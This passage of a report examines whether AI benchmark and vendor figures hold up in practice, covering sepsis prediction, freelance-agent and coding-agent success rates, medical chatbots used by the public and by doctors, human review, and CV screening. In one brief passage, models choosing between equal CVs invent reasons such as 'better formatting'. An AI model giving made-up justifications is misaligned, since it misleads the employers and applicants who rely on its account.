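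Epic reported an ROC AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. Outside studies found values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three of them, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUC of 0.65.

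Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons. The model used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Epic had also checked the model's predictions against something other than a clinical definition of sepsis, and the model did not generalise well across hospitals.

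Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It can be tuned on each hospital's own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it learns from a standard clinical definition. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its ROC AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site.

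The new model still raised many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, its specificity was then 83%, and 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The base-rate formula gives:

(0.60 × 0.041) ÷ (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) ≈ 13%

This matches the observed 13%. Across the four sites, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so the burden looks heavier if you count every score above the alert level. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 such alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

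The same data show how the formula can mislead. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. Combining that base rate with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would have given a prediction that 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would be true. The real figure was 20%, because the model's specificity there was 96%. Wong and colleagues think that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital. At MetroHealth, 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

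The model is unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis patients. A hospital that applied the published sensitivity to everyone with sepsis would overestimate how many the model catches.

Even the alert threshold differed between sites. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set it at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases.

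Using a model can also change the data people later use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. The study was not designed to test whether the new version saves lives.

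### Freelance projects

Tests of office work raise the same difficulties, and AI systems are improving so fast that a score can be out of date within months. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as product designs, videos and data analysis. Its 240 projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

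| Date | Best reported success rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. The November figure, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could shift a score of 41% by about six points either way, so the rise is far too large to be chance. A design firm that ruled out AI agents because of the 2.5% score would have been relying on a badly outdated figure a year later.

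But the firm shouldn't expect an agent to complete 41% of its own projects. In the first round, the few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites. Agents often failed on work such as architecture and games, where they had to look at what they had made and correct it. A podcast studio would therefore have had more success than an architect's office with the same agent.

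The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they consider its tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

The software around a model may matter too. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. The difference, about four projects versus two, could easily be luck. Still, a new prompt, search tool or file converter can change the model's input and behavior.

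An agent that fails 59% of the time may still be worth using. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, though they could compare it with the professional's version. If a firm can spot a bad logo almost as quickly, it loses little by trying the agent first. The hospital can't count on catching a missed nerve this way, because nobody reads the letters marked routine.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

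Success rates can vary widely even within one company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the estimates:

| Tasks | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46%, up from 23% in March |
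| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35%, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October | 25% |

A manager who handed over 100 monitoring tasks would expect to step in on about 21 of them, compared with 75 for 100 tasks of the last kind. The manager could not have predicted both numbers from a single average.

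An agent's work can still be useful when a person has to step in. TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, says that agents fail 75% of the coding tasks in the last row, but the estimate counts only success without help. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

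The figures also allow a rough check of the formula for long tasks. If failures came at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%. The estimated success rate for the longer tasks is higher, at 35%. In March, the same calculation would have given 5%, but the estimate was 13%. Agents may be recovering from mistakes, or the researchers may give them long tasks only when those tasks are simple.

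OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect a change in what its researchers delegate, rather than only a gain in ability. The Rundown AI adds that the success charts in the September report left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks include 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 that nobody can classify, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

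### Where performance carried over

Epic's second sepsis model is the best example here of a maker's figures holding up at other sites. Epic's model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions also did reasonably well. Epic reported an ROC AUC of 0.73 at one site, and the meta-analysis found 0.70 across five outside studies with 145,595 patients. Results varied between hospitals, and three of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

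In both cases, the makers and the outside researchers seem to have measured much the same outcome. Whether a patient comes back to hospital is fairly easy to record the same way everywhere, and the second sepsis model was trained on the clinical definition that the outside study used. That study tested the model only after each site had tuned it on its own patients, so its results don't apply to a hospital that skips this step.

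A model's score can hold up in a new setting and still be too low to justify much reliance on the model. With an ROC AUC of 0.70, the readmission model ranks a patient who won't return above one who will in about three out of ten such pairs. ROC AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so even a hospital that matches the maker's figure exactly must still work out how many of its alarms will be true.

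### Giving the estimate a range

Suppose the vendor's 95% sensitivity comes from a test with 60 emergencies, of which the software caught 57. If that rate holds exactly, the hospital should expect the software to miss 6 of its 120 emergencies a year. But 57 out of 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%, or 15 patients a year. If half of the letters about emergencies leave out a symptom, as in the earlier example, the estimate is about 16, even if the vendor measured the miss rates for both groups of letters perfectly. If the small test also understated those rates, the number could be higher still.

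The hospital can find out how many letters are incomplete by reading some old ones, starting with those of patients who turned out to have a compressed nerve. It should also work out how many such patients its nurses miss now. If the nurses miss 25 a year, software that misses 16 would be an improvement, provided staff use it as the estimate assumes. If they miss 3, even the vendor's own figure is a reason for them to keep reading every letter.

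## Testing the system with the people who will use it

The estimate of 16 missed emergencies a year assumes that staff use the software the way the hospital planned. A vendor's test usually doesn't check this, because the tester gives the system a complete case and marks its answer. In real use, a person decides what to tell the system, reads the reply and then decides what to do, and a mistake at any of these steps can lead to a wrong decision even if the system would have answered the complete case correctly.

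Suppose people give the system enough information in 80% of cases, it then answers correctly 95% of the time, and they follow its correct answers 70% of the time:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 53%

A system that scores 95% alone would then lead people to the right decision in about half of all cases, plus any others they get right without it.

### The Oxford study of advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

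Each participant read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the control, used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

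When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

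In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, apparently because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 users added symptoms later.

Users left roughly half of the remaining correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

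The models themselves caused some of the failures. For example, two users described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to results below 20% for people using the model. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A vendor that has tested its product on simulated users therefore still doesn't know how well real users will do.

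The result for identifying conditions is stronger evidence of a communication problem than the result for choosing a level of care, because the models alone chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time. Even users who followed them perfectly would often have been wrong. The participants were also imagining an illness from a written description. Someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or might panic and describe them worse.

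### Would newer models do better?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are several generations old. An OpenAI spokesperson raised this objection in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) and said the company had since addressed some of the concerns. The Oxford team replied in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

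That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the newer studies mostly test models without users. For example, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11 of 50. These figures give some indication of what the models know, but they don't measure what a worried person would have typed or done next.

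*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required every test message to contain all the clinical facts needed for the right answer. Many Oxford participants failed to supply such facts. The triage study also found that the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 cases where they underrated an emergency. One Oxford participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

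Newer models could well narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context, which should help when users leave out symptoms. It may not help users who receive the right suggestion but choose another.

A larger trial in China may help to settle this. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people, and the researchers finished collecting data in July 2025. According to Veeva, participants made a first guess without help and then used either DeepSeek or a search engine. The Oxford percentages are a good reason to measure how well today's users do with current models, but they are a poor estimate of that performance until results like these are available.

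### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can read a user's medical records. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also says that OpenAI evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, its own benchmark, and that the result is support "people can trust". The post uses the benchmark's name as a credential without giving a score.

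HealthBench is more realistic than an exam. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, it has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the grading rubrics. But it grades only the model's responses, so it doesn't measure what patients do after reading them.

OpenAI's later launch post, *Health in ChatGPT*, reports that every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. That benchmark consists of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations, so it is a strange choice of evidence for a product aimed at patients.

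Within weeks of the first launch, the product also scored very badly on a test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 responses. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

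ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported this as the chatbot failing to send users to the emergency room in 52% of cases that clinicians thought needed it.

A bad score should be checked as carefully as a good one. The 52% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the 64 responses came from only four written cases about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the chatbot underrated none of them in 128 responses.

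Other results don't depend on the asthma cases. In one case, a patient mentioned suicidal thoughts, and a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, the banner appeared in none. The researchers tried more such cases, and the banner appeared for only 4 of 14.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for making a recommendation from a single prompt. In the test, the chatbot was told to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first.

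*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the format matters. The researchers gave the original cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. The table shows how often the models underrated the urgency of the four emergency cases.

| Format | Emergencies underrated |
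|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 35% |
| Message in a patient's own style, free-text answer | 50% |
| Message in a patient's own style, one-letter answer | 21% |

The graders matched the advice in every free-text "miss" to a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to get seen the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. The four-letter scale has no option for such advice. Its safety depends on whether the patient checks their blood sugar, which neither study tested because neither had patients.

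In an earlier version of their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural conversation improves the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after their second experiment, in which free-text answers to patient-style messages scored slightly worse overall than answers in the original format. They also report that the models did badly in every format on the asthma case without test results, although the doctor who checked a sample of answers doubted that the patient needed to go to the emergency department at all.

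*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more cautious pattern in a tool for physicians, so the test format doesn't make every product look reckless.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test is conservative because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as the Oxford study found. That is plausible, but a chatbot that can ask questions might recover some of the missing information. A test without users can't show which effect is larger.

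### Doctors with and without a model

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they should lose less information than the public. But doctors using a model don't automatically score as well as the model alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues and one study by McDuff and colleagues. In all three, researchers scored doctors' answers to written cases.

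| Study | Doctors | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024: diagnosis | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025: treatment and next steps | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025: list of ten possible diagnoses | 20 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The studies in the first two rows used GPT-4, and the study in the third used a Google model. All of these models are now old. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives the margins of error. In the 2024 trial, the model's effect on doctors could have been anywhere between a 4-point loss and an 8-point gain. The 2025 trial found a clearer gain of 3 to 10 points, but doctors with the model took about two minutes longer per case.

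Doctors in the 2024 study could use the model as they liked, and some may have asked it narrow questions or barely used it, so the result doesn't show that they read the right answer and rejected it. When tested alone, the model received the whole case, much as in the Oxford study.

Less experienced users can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. People who know little about a subject have fewer correct answers of their own to give up when a model is wrong.

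### What doctors do when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should make them doubt it. An average score can hide this bias, because a doctor who accepts every answer from a good model will score better overall while adopting all its mistakes.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a model that searches medical literature. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer.

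Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that simply thought about each question twice, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions. They did so much more often when they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer (23 of 25 decisions) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23).

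Adding citations so that doctors can check the answers may therefore make some wrong answers more persuasive. The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Researchers could test this by randomly showing or hiding the citations.

### Penda Health in Nairobi

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, but Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried a model during real visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda first built decision trees into its patient records, but fixed rules did not handle the variety of cases well. An early language-model assistant led to some improvements, but Penda still wanted one that would step in at key decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts. The result was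 AI Consult, which checks the clinician's decisions during the visit and warns of possible mistakes.

The study, in which OpenAI took part, compared clinicians with and without access to the AI Consult tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This is the best evidence here that a model can help in ordinary care, and an exam score could not have provided it. Penda had redesigned the tool around its clinicians' work and encouraged them to use it, so a clinic that just switches on the same model shouldn't expect the same result. Fewer errors also don't necessarily lead to better health for patients.

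### Does a human check make delegation safe?

Many plans for delegation rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. Utah's prescription pilots, for example, begin with physicians reviewing the AI's decisions. Some people think such a check makes delegation safe, others think reviewers approve whatever they see, and others think human overrides now make some decisions worse.

The disagreement comes down to two rates. Let a be the AI's accuracy alone, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then:

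accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

People who trust human review expect reviewers to correct most of the system's wrong answers and spoil few of its right ones. If reviewers approve answers without checking them, they correct and spoil almost none, and the review changes only who gets the blame. Review lowers accuracy when reviewers spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones.

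The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both want AI to support doctors, not replace them. The Penda study, in which AI checked clinicians' work, shows that a second opinion from a model can improve a clinician's decisions. This seems to support the two groups' position, but it doesn't show that clinicians can catch a model's mistakes.

The evidence on rubber-stamping is mixed. Physicians usually accepted CORA's wrong answers when they were convincing, but resisted its wrong answers about two-thirds of the time overall. Reviewers in practice might do worse, because the physicians in that experiment had already committed to their own answers, while someone approving the AI's two-hundredth decision of the day may never form one.

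An August 2026 essay in JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, who co-wrote the licensing proposal, and three others argues against review. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises it. The essay relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that people who were better than the AI improved their results by working with it, but that adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

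One suggested reason is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override a machine even when they know it is more accurate. This tendency seems to be strongest among experts. Another suggested reason is that doctors lose skill as they rely on the AI, so they become worse at checking it.

Chanda and colleagues don't report CORA's own accuracy in these decisions, but it follows from their counts. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), which is better than the physicians did with its help. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right:

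87.5% + (12.5% × 34%) − (87.5% × 10%) ≈ 83%

This matches the reported 82.6% apart from rounding. Physicians who correct 34% of the model's errors raise accuracy only if they change less than about 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the model were 98% accurate, that limit would fall to about 0.7%. An equally careful reviewer can therefore improve a mediocre system but make an excellent one worse.

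That doesn't mean a hospital should drop the check, because these were multiple-choice questions, and physicians who can examine the patient may know something the model doesn't. The JAMA essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that models remain unpredictable in some circumstances. According to Epocrates, it also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

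Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose a nurse rereads all the letters the software marked routine, finds 4 of the 6 missed emergencies, and sends 150 other patients for needless scans. Accuracy falls by more than a percentage point, but four people with compressed nerves get treated in time. The hospital may well think that worth the cost of 150 scans.

So the evidence supports the argument against review for some written diagnostic questions, where the model is clearly better and every mistake does about the same harm. It doesn't support removing the reviewer wherever a model has beaten doctors on a benchmark, or assuming that a reviewer makes a system safe when nobody has measured c and s.

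### What a test with users must include

The test should use the actual product and the kind of people who will work with it. Testing with specialists doesn't show how well a night-shift nurse will use the system, and testing with simulated patients doesn't show how well real patients will. If a reviewer will have to approve 200 decisions a day, reviewers in the test should work at that pace for long enough to get tired or bored.

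A test with the people who will use the system needs three results for the same cases: people without the system, people with it, and the system alone. The tester should assign people or cases to the first two conditions at random. The tester needs the first result to tell whether the system helps, and the third to tell whether a poor combined result comes from the model or from the way people use it.

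The test cases should be as incomplete as real ones, and users should decide for themselves what to tell the system. If the system normally asks questions, it should be able to ask them during the test.

The test must include enough wrong answers to measure how often people catch them. A model that is 98% accurate makes only about two mistakes in 100 cases, which is far too few. The tester can add known errors, including persuasive ones with real-looking sources, as long as no patient's care depends on the answers. Adding errors makes the overall accuracy in the test meaningless, so the tester should report c and s separately and combine them with the system's real error rate. Users who notice that the system is wrong unusually often may also become more suspicious than they would be at work.

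The tester should record what the user told the system, what it replied, and what the user finally did. These records show what to fix. If users leave out symptoms, the system could ask more questions, but if they ignore good advice, it may need to give fewer and clearer options.

The results should count dangerous mistakes separately from wasteful ones. The margin of error should reflect the number of different people and cases, not just the number of responses, so sixteen versions of one asthma case should count as one case.

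## Running a trial on one's own cases and fixing how much to delegate

A test with users shows how people handle a system on prepared cases. Before an organisation hands over real decisions, it also needs to know how well the system does on the organisation's own cases. The hospital can check old letters against later scans, but employers have a harder time because they never learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

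Suppose a company gets 10,000 applications a year for technician jobs. Recruiters read every CV and decide whom to interview. The company is considering software that would reject applicants without anyone reading their CVs, and it could run a trial in this order:

1. Write down the pass mark. The company might require the software to reject fewer strong applicants than its recruiters do, by a margin that chance can't explain.
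2. Draw a random sample of past applications, say 3,000, including those that recruiters rejected. Collect whatever the company knows about how the people it hired turned out.
3. Run the software on the sample, then on new applications as they arrive, without acting on its output. The second part is a silent trial.
4. Have recruiters who have never seen these applications decide on them at their usual pace, without seeing the software's answers.
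5. Have experienced technicians judge which applicants deserved an interview, without knowing what the software or the recruiters decided.
6. Count each kind of error separately, for the whole sample and for each group of applicants.

The manager sets the pass mark first because, after seeing the result, they will be tempted to accept it. Testing on past cases is quick, but the silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old data, such as a new file format or a change in who applies. Recruiters decide the same cases because the software should be compared with the current process, including its mistakes.

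Suppose the technicians pick out 300 strong applicants. The recruiters rejected 60 of them (20%) and the software rejected 36 (12%), so the software passes. But 30 of the 300 had a career break, and the software rejected 9 of those (30%), compared with 27 of the other 270 (10%). With only 30 people, the true rejection rate for strong applicants with career breaks could be from 15% to 49%. The company should collect more applications from people with career breaks before letting the software reject any of them. It should also check how often the software rejects applicants who write their own CVs, since models can favour CVs that a model wrote.

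### Why past decisions make a poor answer key

Skipping the technicians and counting how often the software agrees with the original decisions would be much cheaper. But this measure, called concordance, is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the original decisions were correct.

Suppose recruiters made the right choice on 75% of difficult applications. Software that copied them perfectly would score 100% for agreement and be right 75% of the time. Now take software that is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with the recruiters'. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

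0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70%

The better software gets the lower score. If the recruiters tended to reject people with foreign degrees, the company would also be rewarding software for doing the same.

Records of how employees turned out are better evidence, but they cover only people the company hired. The company may learn from them that the software underrates some good employees, though not how many good applicants the recruiters and the software both turned away. The hospital has a milder version of this problem, because some patients with a compressed nerve may never have had a scan there.

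The technicians' judgement fills part of the gap, although they can be wrong too. A second technician should grade some of the same CVs, so the company knows how often two careful people disagree. The company could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, which is slow but produces evidence that no archive contains.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

Another solution is to write CVs for which the right answer is known in advance. Castleman, Shen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a 2026 conference paper, because they considered past human decisions a poor baseline.

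They started with 186 real job advertisements in 25 categories. A language model listed each job's required and preferred qualifications, then wrote a basic CV with exactly the required ones. To make a weaker candidate, it removed one, two or three of these at random. To make a stronger one, it added the same number of preferred qualifications. Any sensible recruiter should choose a candidate who has everything the other has plus something else relevant.

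The researchers also made pairs of equal candidates by rewording a CV and adding different signs of race or sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The right answer for these pairs was to decline to choose. The researchers checked a sample of the CVs by hand and removed faulty pairs.

They tested nine models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The table shows how often five of the nine picked the better candidate. The ranges cover CVs written by two different models.

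| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Share of errors in which the model declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% |

The better models rarely chose the weaker candidate. GPT-5 did so in only about 1% of all pairs, and most of its other errors were refusals to choose. Those refusals are fairly harmless if a recruiter then reads both CVs, but a product that has to rank everyone can't leave a pair undecided. If GPT-5 chose at random wherever it would otherwise refuse, it would put the weaker candidate first in about 7% of pairs that differ by one qualification, assuming its errors there split between refusals and wrong choices as they do overall. Castleman and colleagues suspect that pairs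 this close are common in competitive hiring.

Models had more trouble with equal candidates. Most still chose one in more than 10% of pairs, sometimes inventing a reason such as "better formatting" when the two CVs looked much alike. When the CVs stated race and sex explicitly, models favoured White men over equal candidates less often (14%) than they favoured the other groups (24% on average). When the researchers made the models choose, GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. An employer therefore can't assume that a model is biased, or in which direction.

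The researchers also tried real CVs that people had posted on Reddit, with names and details removed. With these CVs, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average, so the main results are probably optimistic. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can spot an extra qualification on paper, whereas real applicants usually have different strengths. The test also couldn't measure job performance, because its applicants were fictional.

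The company can still use the method on its own advertisements. A model that fails such easy comparisons should not reject applicants, so the company can concentrate its trial on models that pass.

### The law on tests given to people

US employers have had to think about this for decades because of rules about testing people. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the rules to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court decided that a hiring practice could be illegal if it disproportionately excluded minority candidates, whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Once someone shows that a test has a disparate impact, the employer has to show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

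The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have given employers the framework for assessing such effects and validating tests since 1978, according to the law firm Seyfarth. To validate a typing test, an employer has to connect it to the job. Pointing out that good typists tend to be clever isn't enough. By the same standard, a model's exam score wouldn't validate its choice of technicians, but the company's trial might.

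The federal government is dismantling much of this framework. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies them, including in the Uniform Guidelines. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the opinion would let employers defend a practice by showing that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests are job-related. Employers would then not have to show that an aptitude test is job-related, which is what this kind of trial is supposed to test.

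The opinion doesn't change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that applicants can still bring private claims and state-law claims. The EEOC put rescinding the guidelines on its July agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that its proposal has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

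An employer that buys screening software today therefore faces less federal enforcement, but it could still have to defend the software in court. Records from testing the software on its own cases would help it much more than a vendor's benchmark score.

### A rule for choosing how much to delegate

Passing the trial doesn't settle whether to delegate, because the company also has to count what errors and oversight cost. A reasonable rule is to delegate when:

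expected loss from AI errors + cost of the AI and its oversight < expected loss from present errors + cost of the present process

The expected loss is the number of errors of each kind multiplied by the harm each one does. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are strong. Rejecting a strong applicant costs the company $400 in further searching, and interviewing an unsuitable one costs $100. Having a recruiter read a CV costs $4, and the software costs $5,000 a year.

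The company can keep its recruiters, let the software decide while a recruiter reads a random 10% of applications, or have a recruiter reread every CV the software rejects. Suppose that in the third case the recruiter passes half of the strong applicants the software rejected, but also 240 more unsuitable ones.

| | Recruiters decide | Software, 10% sample | Software, all rejections reread |
|---|---|---|---|
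| Strong applicants rejected | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 900 | 1,080 | 1,320 |
| Loss from errors | $170,000 | $156,000 | $156,000 |
| Reading and software | $40,000 | $9,000 | $37,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $165,000 | $193,000 |

Keeping the present process costs $45,000 a year more than delegating with a sample, and 80 more strong applicants lose their chance of an interview. The company is used to these errors, so they are easier to overlook than errors from delegating, and people often treat not delegating as the safe choice.

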